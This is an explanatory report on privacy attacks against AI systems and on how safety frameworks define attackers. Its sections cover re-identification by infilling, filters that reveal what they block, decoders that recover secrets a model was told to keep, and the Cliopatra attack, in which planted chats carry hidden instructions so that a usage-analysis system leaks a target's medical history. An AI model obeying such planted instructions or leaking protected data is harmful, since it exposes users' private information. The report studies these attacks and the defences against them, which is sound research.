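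Xin and colleagues also tried replacing the records with synthetic ones from a model trained with differential privacy. Even with an epsilon of 1,024, which is far too large for the mathematical limit to be meaningful, the attacker recovered only about 10 per cent of the information in the patient records. But the synthetic records were useless for answering the exam questions. A model given them got 42 per cent right, compared with 69 per cent with the originals and 44 per cent with no patient description.

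### Filling in the blanks

A reader may also want to recover the masked words. Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*, varied the attacker's background knowledge, which they represented as a collection of documents. Their system searches the collection for passages that seem relevant to a gap, and a language model uses them to fill it in. The system then moves on to the next gap, with the earlier guesses in place.

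They tested it on Wikipedia biographies, rulings of the European Court of Human Rights and fictional clinical notes. The table shows the share of masked details that the smaller of their two models recovered word for word.

| Attacker's documents | Biographies | Court rulings | Clinical notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 1% | 18% |
| Related documents | 8% | 11% | 19% |
| Related documents and the other originals | 10% | 14% | 42% |
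| All of these and the original itself | 80% | 66% | 91% |

The last row is a worst case, since an attacker who has the original already knows what the masks hide, so the third row is more useful. There the attacker has the other originals. Most of the invented patients had several notes, so he often had unmasked notes about the same patient, and he recovered more than twice as many details as before. Alice's employer gained in the same way from a second hospital's records.

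The related documents for the clinical notes included the patients' own structured records, but these barely improved the result. Charpentier and Lison suspect that their system could not find what it needed in that format. A better system might, so the 19 per cent figure is weak evidence of how well masking would protect a patient from someone with access to her records.

Counting only exact answers also misses partial success. When given related documents, the larger model filled 11 per cent of the gaps in the court rulings exactly, but 47 per cent of the words it guessed appeared in the originals.

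Recovering a few details seldom revealed who the applicant was. Given only the masked rulings, a ranking program put the right person among its ten best guesses, out of 127 candidates, 28 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent by chance. Using related documents to fill the gaps raised the figure only to about 32 per cent. The rates may be lower for private documents, because these rulings are public and the models may have seen them in training.

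*Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation* (2025), by the same two researchers, repeats the attack on the court rulings with a model that reasons before it answers, and combines the model's guesses from several runs. With general background documents, reasoning raised the share of details recovered from 14.5 to 15.3 per cent. When the attacker had the originals, it raised the share from 48.7 to 57.2 per cent. At least with the small model used, reasoning helped little unless the attacker had the originals.

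### Filters that reveal what they block

Developers can also redact a model's answers as it writes them. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot has long had an option to block suggestions that match public code. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a stricter filter, which stopped a model from writing any run of ten tokens on a list taken from its training data. With the filter, the largest model they tested repeated four training passages exactly, down from more than 12,000.

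This succeeded almost completely by the usual test. But models still produced near copies that differed by a space, a spelling mistake or a capital letter, and any reader would recognise them as the same text.

A year later, Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, showed that such a filter can itself reveal what is in the training data. If the filter blocks every passage in the training data, then any passage the system produces was not in the data. If the system fails to write the obvious next words of a passage, the attacker can infer that the filter blocked them and that the passage was in the data.

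They tried this on Copilot with code added to a popular project on different dates. With the filter on, Copilot could produce all the code they tested from after October 2021, but not all the earlier code. They concluded that GitHub had last collected training data in that month, which was also the cut-off for other OpenAI models of the time.

In a simulation, researchers added 1,000 secret cryptographic keys, which the model had never seen, to a filter's list of forbidden text. An attacker who knew only the standard first line of a key file recovered about 90 per cent of them, using roughly 340,000 requests on average. Training the model with differential privacy would not have helped, because the leak came from the filter. A company that uses such a filter has to include it in any privacy claim about the system.

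The same weakness can affect monitors that compare requests from different customers. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a defence that rejects an image if anyone has recently submitted a similar one. An attacker who submitted images and saw which ones the system rejected could tell, without error, which of 2,000 images other people had already sent. The cross-account monitors that companies might use against indirect questions could reveal other customers' requests in a similar way if customers can see what triggers them.

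### Secrets in a model's instructions

A personal assistant may need to read its owner's calendar, messages and account details, and operators often tell it to keep some of this information private. Fairoze and colleagues tested whether a secret like this affects answers that never mention it. They gave eight commercial models a random number and told them never to reveal it. The models refused all 160 direct requests for the number.

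The researchers then collected the models' answers to 18 ordinary tasks, such as making up numbers or writing a recipe or a short paragraph. For each target model and secret length, they drew 1,000 secrets and collected ten answers per task for each secret. They trained small language models, called decoders, to predict the secret from the answers and tested them on a held-out tenth of the data.

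The decoders recovered one-digit secrets every time from six models and 99 per cent of the time from Grok 4.1 Fast, but only 37 per cent of the time from GPT-5.4 nano. They also recovered every two-digit secret from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For four-digit secrets, where a guess succeeds once in 10,000 tries, they got the whole number 82 per cent of the time from Opus and 44 per cent of the time from Gemini 3.1 Pro. For eight-digit secrets, their best result was on Gemini 3.1 Pro, where they got 41 per cent of individual digits right, compared with 10 per cent by chance. The first digit was the easiest to recover, and the decoders always got it right for that model.

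The 82 per cent success rate came from an adaptive attack, in which each request depended on the digits recovered so far. With fixed requests, the rate for Opus was 44 per cent. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, adapting the requests lowered the rate from 44 to 23 per cent.

The attacker needs to know the model, the kind of context, the secret's length and that the operator has singled out the secret for protection. The attacker also needs enough access to the same model to train a decoder.

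The attack failed in several conditions. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast leaked nothing measurable when the secret had four or more digits. For two-digit secrets, no model leaked detectably on tasks that asked for prose or conversation, so the "ordinary requests" behind the best results were mostly requests for lists or tables of numbers.

The attack also succeeded less often when the context contained other numbers. When the secret was one line in a cluttered memory file, the success rate for two-digit secrets fell to 3 per cent for Opus and 1 per cent, no better than chance, for GPT-5.4, but was still 60 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For four-digit secrets among other numbers, the rates for Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranged from 0.3 to 2.3 per cent, which is at least 30 times chance but far below 82 per cent. The two tests differed in other ways too, so the extra numbers may not explain the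 whole drop.

The decoder scored perfectly on two-digit secrets, but every secret in the test had also appeared in its training examples, with different answers. This is still a fair test of the attack, because an attacker can easily practise on all 100 possible values, though he could not do the same for an eight-digit number.

### A gap where the number should be

Fairoze and colleagues think the models leak because they avoid the protected number. Suppose a model that picks numbers from 00 to 99 with equal probability is told to protect 42 and then writes 1,000 numbers. The chance that it would miss 42 by accident is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. If 42 is the only number missing, it is almost certainly the secret. After only 100 numbers, about 36 other values would be missing by accident, so the absence of 42 would reveal much less.

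Real models do not pick numbers evenly, so the attacker needs to know what the model's answers look like with other secrets before he can recognise what is missing. With four-digit secrets, the decoder also has to use broader patterns, such as how often numbers start with a certain digit, because 1,000 numbers leave at least 9,000 of the 10,000 possibilities unused and a gap alone does not identify the secret.

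The researchers measured avoidance with a score they call suppression:

suppression = 1 − (how often the model writes the secret ÷ how often it would by chance)

A score of 1 means the model never writes the secret, and a score of 0 means it writes the secret as often as it would by chance. Opus scored 0.63 on two-digit secrets, so it wrote the secret about a third as often as it would have by chance.

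Two findings support the explanation. First, when the context held several numbers, the decoders recovered the protected one but did no better than chance on the others. Second, across the eight models, those that suppressed more also leaked more, with a rank correlation of 0.95. But most of that correlation comes from the difference between models that leak and models that hardly do, and there was no clear relationship among the three leakiest.

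Third, stronger instructions often made the secrets easier to recover. The table shows the share of digits recovered from two-digit secrets under different instructions, with decoders trained only on the standard instruction. Random guessing would recover 10 per cent.

| Model | Long formal policy | Standard instruction | One short line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64% | 43% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62% | 42% | 17% |
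| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68% | 70% | 69% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 6% | 5% | 5% |

An operator who wrote a page of rules to protect a customer's PIN could therefore make the PIN easier to recover from Opus or GPT-5.4. The short line may have done well partly because the decoders had not been trained on it. But they had not been trained on the formal policy either, and that policy leaked more than the standard instruction. Similarly, refusals helped attackers find deleted questions in unlearned models.

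The answers leak the secret through more than the numbers they avoid. In a further test with 178 real users' requests and one-digit secrets, the researchers deleted every digit from the answers before analysing them, as a filter that blocks digits would. They still recovered the secret 61 per cent of the time from Opus, using a numerical summary of each answer's meaning, and 41 per cent of the time from GPT-5.4, using features such as the length of the answer.

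### How much do laboratory secrets matter?

The attacker can ask as many questions as he likes, but nearly all of them go to his own account, where he gives the model invented secrets and learns how its answers change. The target's operator sees none of these, and in the adaptive attack the target gets only one request for each digit. The unlimited questioning is therefore a weaker objection than it sounds, though it is also reasonable to object that these are random numbers in a laboratory.

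The preparation is also affordable. At August 2026 prices, it cost about $134 for two-digit secrets in Opus and about $5,000 for an adaptive attack on four-digit ones. An attacker can use a trained decoder against anyone whose assistant runs on the same model, but has to start again when the model changes. Newer models have since replaced the ones in these tests. Fairoze and colleagues found signs that more capable models leak more, but with only eight models, leaving one out could make the result statistically insignificant.

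The objection that the tested secrets are artificial is stronger, because few real secrets are random numbers of known length that an operator has singled out for protection. An assistant that answers strangers' emails also has little reason to send them lists of random numbers. A PIN comes close to the tested case, but an attacker cannot list every possible password, diagnosis or business plan and practise on them.

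The test closest to everyday use involved memories that an assistant keeps about its user. The researchers gave Opus random selections of 15 memories from one invented user's profile and asked it to do routine tasks. They then trained a classifier to tell from the answers whether a given memory had been in the context. In one case, the classifier correctly detected a memory about books on adoption from an email about productivity at work that never mentioned the books.

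The classifier detected 64 per cent of the memories that were present, but it also reported 32 per cent of the absent ones as present. A model that looked only for explicit mentions detected 8 per cent, with a false alarm rate of 2.4 per cent. When the researchers set the classifier to the same false alarm rate, it detected 14 per cent. The leak is real but weak, and it indicates whether a memory was present without revealing what an unknown memory says.

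For short numeric secrets, the risk is too serious for an operator to rely on an instruction to keep them private. Fairoze and colleagues suggest training models so that their answers do not vary with the protected value. This might work for PINs, where the possible values are known, but nobody knows how to do it for every secret someone might write in words. A simpler precaution is to keep the number out of the model's context and let ordinary software check it.

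## What did the dispute over Anthropic's usage-analysis tool show?

AI companies want to know what people use their models for, but customers tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages. Anthropic built a system called Clio, in which language models read the chats and researchers see only descriptions of large groups of chats. In March 2026 three privacy researchers published an attack on Clio, and in August Anthropic detailed which attackers it thinks the system has to withstand.

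### How Clio works and what Anthropic claimed

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues describe the system in *Clio* (2024). It has five main steps:

1. A language model reads each chat and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted. Its instructions tell it to leave out names, places and other identifying details.
2. A program converts the answers into lists of numbers and groups similar ones together.
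3. The system drops any group with too few chats or too few accounts, much as k-anonymity requires a minimum number of matching records.
4. A second model writes a title and a short description for each group, again with instructions to omit private information.
5. A third model rates each description for privacy from 1 to 5, and the system removes those that score 1 or 2.

Anthropic claimed that the results "do not contain or reveal any private user information", including information about small groups and organisations. It makes a similar promise on its customer help page, *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* Tamkin and colleagues thought a mathematical guarantee would be difficult to give for free text, so they relied on several layers of protection and on tests. In a sample of 5,000 chats, the checking model found private information in about 10 per cent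 of the original chats, 1.5 per cent of the answers from the first step and none of the final descriptions. The checking model was correct on 98 per cent of 1,237 examples, about half of which contained invented private details.

Text that could identify someone only with substantial extra context scored a 4 on the rating scale, and text that narrowed the possibilities to several thousand people scored a 3. Both scores were acceptable. The test therefore mainly measured what a stranger could learn from the descriptions, and it measured little of what a reader with side information could learn. The paper named two remaining privacy risks: personal details might slip through several layers, and a description might expose a whole community. It did not consider an attacker who adds their own chats.

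### Planted chats

Anyone with an account can add to the data that Clio analyses. In *Cliopatra* (2026), Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz used this to attack one person at a time. Their attacker submits chats that resemble the target's, so that Clio groups them together. The planted chats bring the group up to the minimum size, so the target may be the only real person in it. They also contain hidden instructions for the models to include the target's medical history in the group's description.

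The researchers attacked a local copy of Clio, not Anthropic's live system. They chose Clio because Anthropic had documented it better than other companies had documented their tools. They had Claude write 100 chats about invented patients and hid each one in turn among 1,000 real chats from a public collection, WildChat. The attacker knew the patient's age, sex and one symptom, and had a list of 47 possible diseases. A language model given only this information, without Clio's output, guessed the right disease 22 per cent of the time.

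The table shows the results with four families of models running the copy. In the second column, the attacker guesses whenever he can't get an answer from the descriptions. In the last two columns, he gives no answer in those cases.

| Models in the copy | Right, with guesses | Answered without guessing | Share of those answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 71% | 65% | 98.4% |
| Gemma | 37% | 19% | 100% |
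| Llama | 37% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 34% | 17% | 100% |

The paper's headline figure, that the attack works on up to 65 per cent of chats, comes from the copy of Clio that ran on Qwen. With Claude models, for which Anthropic wrote Clio's instructions, the figure was 17 per cent. That figure does not measure Anthropic's own system either, because one of the original models was no longer available and the researchers had to use a newer one.

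With Claude, half of the attacker's 34 correct answers were guesses. When the researchers improved the guessing by showing the model an example of each disease, guesses alone were right 36 per cent of the time and the attack raised this to 44 per cent, a modest average gain. But the attacker could be confident in the 17 answers that were not guesses, whereas guessing would have been right for only four of those people.

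The attack became much less effective as the number of chats grew. An attacker who knew five of a target's symptoms could give an answer for 26 per cent of targets among 1,000 chats, 8 per cent among 10,000 and 2 per cent among 100,000. The last figure represents two people out of 100. Both answers were right, but two cases are too few to establish how accurate the attack is among 100,000 chats. Annamalai and colleagues argue that exposing even a handful of people with certainty is a serious breach.

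They also tried the attack on 100 chats about building apps, each containing an API key, which works like a password for software. With Claude models, the attacker recovered 56 of the keys, which nobody could have guessed. However, each chat included a request for the key to appear exactly as written, which may have made the models more likely to repeat it.

### Why the privacy check missed the leaks

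The researchers ran Clio's privacy check on 163 group descriptions from which the attacker had extracted a disease. It flagged none of them and gave more than half the top score of 5. Using a stronger Claude model as the checker made no difference. The checker's explanations were that the descriptions contained no names or places, that many people share an age and sex, and that the symptoms were common.

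Each of those statements is true. A stranger could not identify anyone from a description of a 47-year-old man with a cough and a history of lung cancer, but a colleague who knows about the cough might learn from it that the man has had cancer. The 98 per cent accuracy figure came from a test in which the private details included names, addresses and financial information, which a model can detect without any background information about the person.

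A human reviewer might find a description of one patient odd in a report about thousands of users, so the researchers made a second version of the attack that disguised the result as a description of an ordinary request. With Claude models, the disguised version worked on 25 per cent of targets, compared with 26 per cent for the undisguised one. About 15 per cent of the disguised descriptions still mentioned the target's age, sex or symptoms. The researchers did not measure how many disguised descriptions a human reviewer would have caught.

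### Google's alternative

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system that Google researchers had already designed with differential privacy, which limits each chat's effect on the output. A model chooses up to five keywords for each chat from a fixed list. The system counts the keywords in each group, adds random noise to the counts and passes only the most common keywords to the model that writes the description. That model never receives a chat or a summary of one, so instructions hidden in a chat cannot reach it. The grouping step also uses noise. The limit on each chat's effect holds even if an attacker wrote all the others.

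Annamalai and colleagues tried their attack on a simplified version of Urania with ε set to 25. The attacker was right between 15 and 51 per cent of the time, depending on the models, and 48 per cent of the time with Claude. He had always been right on the copy of Clio. The noise sometimes put an unrelated disease in the description, so the attacker could no longer trust it. With ε set to 50, he was right between 58 and 100 per cent of the time.

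An ε of 25 guarantees almost nothing in the worst case, so the result is evidence about one attack, not a proof of safety. The test also put Urania at a disadvantage, because the keyword list included every disease the attacker was looking for. The paper reports how accurate the attacker's answers were but not how often he could answer, so the comparison does not show how many people each system exposed. Kairouz co-wrote both *Urania* and *Cliopatra*, so he has an interest in the result.

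Urania's protection makes its descriptions less informative. Liu and colleagues compared its topics with those from a simplified version of Clio. Urania covered 91 per cent of the simplified Clio's topics without noise, 72 per cent with a total ε of 17, and 8 per cent with a total ε of 5. Its descriptions could also be vague or wrong. For a chat in which someone asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the simplified Clio gave "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania gave "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology".

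More data can reduce this loss of detail, because the noise needed to hide one chat does not grow with the number of chats. In November 2026, Google published an analysis of 2.1 million Gemini conversations about making and editing images, *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses …* by Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues. They used Urania with a total ε of at most 0.04, so the published results can raise the odds anyone gives to a guess about a single conversation by no more than about 4 per cent. The results still included about 800 groups, some with titles as specific as "Restaurant Menu Design with Food Images and Pricing". Tucker-Ray and colleagues did not measure how many topics the noise had hidden.

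Urania's guarantee covers one conversation at a time. Epsilons add up across conversations, so the limit for a person with 25 conversations in the sample would be an ε of 1, and someone who discusses an illness every day could have more than 25. Protecting everything a user writes is still an open problem for Urania. Even so, companies can no longer argue that formal guarantees are unavailable for this kind of analysis. *SHIP* (2026) compares five methods that provide them.

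### Anthropic's threat model and outside test

By August 2026 Anthropic had renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights" and let three outside teams, from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR, design studies with it. Each study used about 250,000 conversations. The researchers never saw the conversations, but Anthropic (2026) announced in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* that it was releasing descriptions of the groups of conversations to the public. Its staff had first read each description and had edited or removed between 1.8 and 3.3 per cent of the groups in each study.

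The *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) includes a threat model. The attacker may want to link a named person to a conversation, learn a sensitive fact about someone, or expose a small group or an organisation. He knows how the system works and has the most capable AI models. His side information, which is "in scope, but bounded", includes anything a member of the public could reasonably obtain, such as news reports, social media posts, public records and other published datasets. The list does not include what a relative or colleague knows privately. In *Cliopatra*, by contrast, the attacker may have learned about the symptoms from a friend.

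Anthropic gave an earlier version of this threat model and the group descriptions to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London, which studies privacy mainly by trying to break it. The lab had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude use, with an offer of more. It could not identify any user or find any violation of the threat model, but it linked one group to a popular open-source project because the description repeated distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic did not count this as a privacy violation, but plans to raise the minimum group size substantially and make descriptions less likely to repeat such phrases.

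The result suggests that people who only read the published descriptions pose little risk. Researchers using AI and web search could identify some of the scientists in the company's published interviews, as *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) also found. But a description of a large group gives an attacker much less to search for.

Anthropic considers planted chats possible but too difficult to be worth the effort. It publishes the dates of a study's sample only afterwards, so an attacker would not know when to submit his chats or what question the researchers were asking. His chats would also have to be picked at random from a very large number, form a group above the minimum size, and pass automated and human review.

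Random sampling is a stronger obstacle than the *Cliopatra* experiments suggest, because those experiments always included the target's chat. If a study samples one conversation in 400, an attacker would have to submit about 20,000 planted chats to get 50 into the sample. The target's own chat would still have only a one in 400 chance of selection, however many the attacker planted. The risk would be higher for someone who discussed the same illness in many chats.

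### Where the two sides differ

Annamalai and colleagues reply that Anthropic's expansion of access weakens these obstacles. Outside researchers know what a study will ask and may know when it will take place, and they or people they know could plant chats accordingly. Anthropic considered a malicious researcher only as someone who might try to slip a harmful question past its reviewers. It considered planted chats separately, as the work of an outsider who knows nothing about the study in advance. Its threat model includes neither a malicious researcher who also plants chats nor instructions hidden in chats.

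They also doubt that the number of chats needed would stop a determined attacker. They accept that an attack could take millions of chats, but cite an Anthropic report from September 2026 as evidence that malicious users already operate on that scale. They think an audit is most informative when it assumes an attacker more capable than the most practical one today.

The Imperial College test does not contradict *Cliopatra*, because the two tested different attackers. The Imperial team worked from finished descriptions and could not plant chats before the studies ran. Annamalai and colleagues could plant chats and knew that their target was in the data, but they faced no random sampling or human review. The dispute is therefore mainly about which attacker a "privacy-preserving" system has to withstand. Anthropic excludes attacks that it considers out of proportion to the reward, whereas its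 critics want the protection to hold even if someone finds an easier way to carry them out.

Damien Desfontaines, a privacy consultant who specialises in differential privacy, took a position between the two in March 2026. In *Research highlight*, he wrote that Clio's layers of protection had originally seemed reasonable to him, and that he had not criticised them because nobody had demonstrated a real risk. He took *Cliopatra* as further evidence that people easily overestimate such protections. He wants companies to define their attackers and analyse their systems' privacy as carefully as cryptographers do, and, if they offer no provable guarantee, to explain why they think one is unnecessary.

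Desfontaines also conceded that Clio might not need differential privacy in practice, because Anthropic was not sharing the data publicly, probably had good internal controls, and analysed only a sample of conversations. But he objected that the 2024 paper did not rely on these facts and presented the design as safe in itself, so readers might expect it to be just as safe in a more open setting.

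Anthropic has since supplied much of what he asked for, including a defined attacker and reasons for excluding others. But it has published descriptions from three studies, so the first of his reasons no longer applies to those studies. The argument against planted chats now depends largely on random sampling, the secrecy of each study's dates and human review. To test this argument, Anthropic could give an outside team a study's plan in advance and let the team plant chats about invented people in a private copy of the complete system.

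## What do current misuse evaluations assume the attacker knows?

Anthropic's threat model for its usage-analysis tool sets out what an attacker may want, know and have. AI companies also publish safety frameworks, which describe what the companies will do if tests show that a model could help someone cause mass harm. Most of these describe the attacker in only a few words, such as "novice" or "expert".

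### Novices, experts and well-resourced teams

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (James Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, collected the descriptions of attackers in the frameworks that twelve developers had published by April 2026. It covered cyberattacks and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) weapons. Magic, which builds coding models, was unusually exact, describing a cyber attacker with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and a million dollars' worth of computing. Amazon described the CBRN attacker as "a non-subject matter expert", and Google DeepMind referred to "low to medium resourced actors". Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described no attacker for either kind of harm.

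James Zhang concludes that many frameworks name the harm but do not explicitly describe the attacker. He also finds that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have published very little about the attackers they have in mind, although they cannot withdraw a model once people have downloaded it.

Anthropic and OpenAI each set two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. The table takes them from the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The last column shows what each company compares the model's help with.

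| Threshold | Attacker | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree | none stated |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | "a well-resourced team", for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | the best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, known weapons ("High") | a "novice" with "a basic relevant technical background" | the tools available in 2021 |
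| OpenAI, novel weapons ("Critical") | "an expert" | none stated |

Anthropic has changed its policy's definition of the more capable attacker more than once. In March 2025 it added a threshold for help to "moderately resourced state programs", according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). The April 2026 version, which James Zhang quotes, gave the example of "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Anthropic revised the threshold again in May. A state programme and a team with a few recent PhDs know different things, so a test that rules out serious help to one may not rule it out for the other.

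OpenAI defines its cyber thresholds by what the model can do, without specifying an attacker. A model can reach the Critical level by carrying out new kinds of attack "given only a high level desired goal". In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model had reached this level, because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The attacker's own knowledge matters little when a model can do all the work, but it matters more when a weaker model gets stuck at one stage, because a skilled attacker may be able to complete that stage himself.

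These descriptions may soon change. In May 2026, OpenAI called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026), but in August the company announced that it was rewriting the document (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

Vague descriptions of attackers are part of a wider lack of precision in safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

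Several companies promise that their tests will reflect what real attackers could do. James Zhang points out that nobody can check this promise without knowing which attacker the company means. For example, a tester has to decide how many attempts to allow. If a model succeeds at a task 2 per cent of the time, an attacker has about a 10 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five independent tries, and an 87 per cent chance in 100. Either number of tries could be realistic, depending on the attacker's time and money.

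### Six attributes of an attacker

James Zhang proposes that developers describe each attacker by six attributes before testing starts, much as medical researchers register their plans before a trial. One attribute, operational infrastructure, has four tiers, and each of the others has five.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | uses existing AI tools | makes breakthroughs in AI |
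| Prior domain knowledge | knows nothing relevant | has an expert's intuitive mastery |
| Organisational capacity | one person or a small cluster | an institution of 100 or more people |
| Operational infrastructure | publicly available resources | large, permanent facilities |
| Financial capacity | under $1,000 | over $10 million |
| Time horizon | under a day | over six months |

Prior domain knowledge covers what the attacker can do in the dangerous subject without AI. The middle tiers are people who can follow instructions, those who can plan an approach, and those who can carry out the work and solve problems on their own. Keeping this attribute separate makes it possible to describe, for example, a small extremist group that has little money but knows the subject well, whereas a label such as "low-resource actor" would leave out that knowledge.

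The scheme would make tests easier to compare, even between companies that worry about different attackers. But a single tier for a whole subject doesn't specify which parts of it the attacker knows. Two chemists could both belong in the second-highest tier while being stuck on different steps of the same task, and a model whose answers cover only one of those steps would help only one chemist.

### Compared with what?

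Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to what people could already do without it. A company that reports only what its model can do may overstate the danger, since a search engine might provide the same help. Measuring marginal risk requires a baseline, and companies choose different ones. OpenAI compares the help its models give novices with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT, while one of Anthropic's thresholds includes the best models of 2023 in its baseline. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's cyber threshold assumes a world "without generative AI" and finds no stated baseline in OpenAI's cyber thresholds.

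Some companies measure risk relative to their competitors' models, and Stelling and colleagues warn that this could let standards slip across the industry. If each of ten successive releases made an attacker 10% more likely to succeed than with the best model already available, each company could call its own contribution small. But after all ten, the attacker would be 2.6 times as likely to succeed as before the first.

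The baseline also includes what the attacker already knows, as it does in the leakage score for a model's replies. A company that reports a single figure for marginal risk is therefore assuming a particular attacker, whether or not it describes that attacker.

### Novices in a laboratory and at a computer

An uplift trial measures marginal risk by comparing participants who are allowed to use a model with participants who are allowed to use only the internet. The difference in their results is the uplift. The results of two such trials published in 2026 seem to conflict.

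*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks of the kind needed to produce a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without their usual safety filters, so the trial measured help that ordinary customers might not get.

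Only four people with models (5.2 per cent) and five without (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks. With so few successes, the trial could have missed a real benefit. On growing cells, the easiest of the three, 69 per cent of those with models succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of those without, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean that models made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

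*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), from Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, reports a study in which participants answered difficult biology questions and did programming tasks, with no laboratory work. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a plausible range of 2.63 to 6.87. Experts without models also answered four of the question sets, and the novices with models outscored them on three.

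The comparison with experts favours the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had up to 13 hours for the most complex tasks. The trial was also small. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy did the written and multiple-choice tasks, and 47 people with technical backgrounds did the programming tasks, usually one task each.

Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the two trials, since the first range ends just below the start of the second. A better explanation is that they measured different things. A person can know the right answer and still contaminate a dish of cells. Participants in the laboratory also had eight weeks and unlimited attempts, so those without models had time to find much of the information elsewhere. If 80 per cent of participants could find what they needed without a model, even a perfect model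 could make success at that part of the work only 1.25 times as likely. A model can help much more with a hard question that few people can answer using a search engine.

The laboratory participants also struggled to get reliable help. On one task, the models often gave them wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People in both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single model. In the other trial, the models often scored higher alone than the novices using them. A specialist might have asked better questions and noticed more of the errors, but neither trial tested this. Hong and colleagues found no sign that people with more biology experience gained more from the models. However, they could check only one task, and nearly all the participants had very little experience.

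One part of the second trial did supply side information. For a long virology task, Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave the novices the published paper that described the method, but did not give it to the models. They expected this to reduce the measured uplift, because the novices no longer had to find the paper. The task therefore measured how much a model helps someone who already has the main source, rather than someone starting with nothing.

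Both trials used models from 2025 that newer ones have replaced, so neither result is a good estimate of the help available now.

### Who may take part in a trial

Uplift trials have disagreed about who counts as a novice and how much uplift is worrying. In July 2026, researchers from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights proposed a common set of criteria. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, ask testers to define three things before they start:

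- the participants, with a minimum and a maximum level of knowledge
- the attack, including which stages a plan must cover and how much harm it must aim to cause
- material uplift, meaning an improvement over public tools that is statistically significant and large enough to matter.

For biology, participants must have passed at least one relevant college course but must not have finished a degree in the subject. For nuclear weapons there is no minimum, and the maximum is two courses.

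The researchers tested the criteria by having participants write attack plans, which experts graded without knowing who had used a model. One group planned without a model on the first day and revised the plans with one on the second. Another group never used a model, and a third used one from the start. This design separates help with writing a new plan from help with improving an existing one. The second kind is closer to the help an attacker would get after working out most of a plan, although every participant was a novice.

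The people who revised their plans had an extra day as well as a model. The group without a model did not return on the second day, so the study cannot show how much people would have improved with only the extra time.

Some plans written with the model's help were rated as good as expert instruction, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. They tested the model before its release, so the result does not describe what customers could get from it. Like the computer-based trial, the study measured the plans people could write, and nobody tried to carry one out.

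### What companies publish about experts

Companies know that experts could misuse their models too. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, OpenAI identified two main ways its ChatGPT Agent could help people develop biological threats. It could teach beginners or make experts' work easier.

To assess the risk from expert attackers, developers often rely on red-teaming, in which specialists question a model and judge how useful it would be to an attacker. James Zhang describes such exercises by Anthropic and OpenAI. The specialists who tested Claude Opus 4.6 tended to think it could speed up research but not produce truly new ideas. Even after extensive tests, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that the model would help a moderately resourced state programme.

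An expert's opinion of a model does not measure how much the expert gains from using it. Gupta and colleagues note that the expert exercises they reviewed from the two companies had no control groups and no thresholds set in advance. James Zhang adds that the results depend on which experts take part and what resources they have.

### One missing step

A simple calculation shows how much the choice of attacker can matter. Anterola and colleagues use a standard formula for cyberattacks in which every step has to succeed:

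chance of success = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here each p is the chance of completing one step, given that all the earlier steps worked. In this invented example, a task has five steps. Someone who does not know how to do a step has a 0.2 chance of completing it, or 0.6 with the model's help. Someone who knows how to do it has a 0.95 chance with or without the model.

A novice knows none of the steps, and a specialist knows all except the fifth. Suppose the model refuses to help with the first four steps because they look dangerous, but answers questions about the fifth because it looks harmless.

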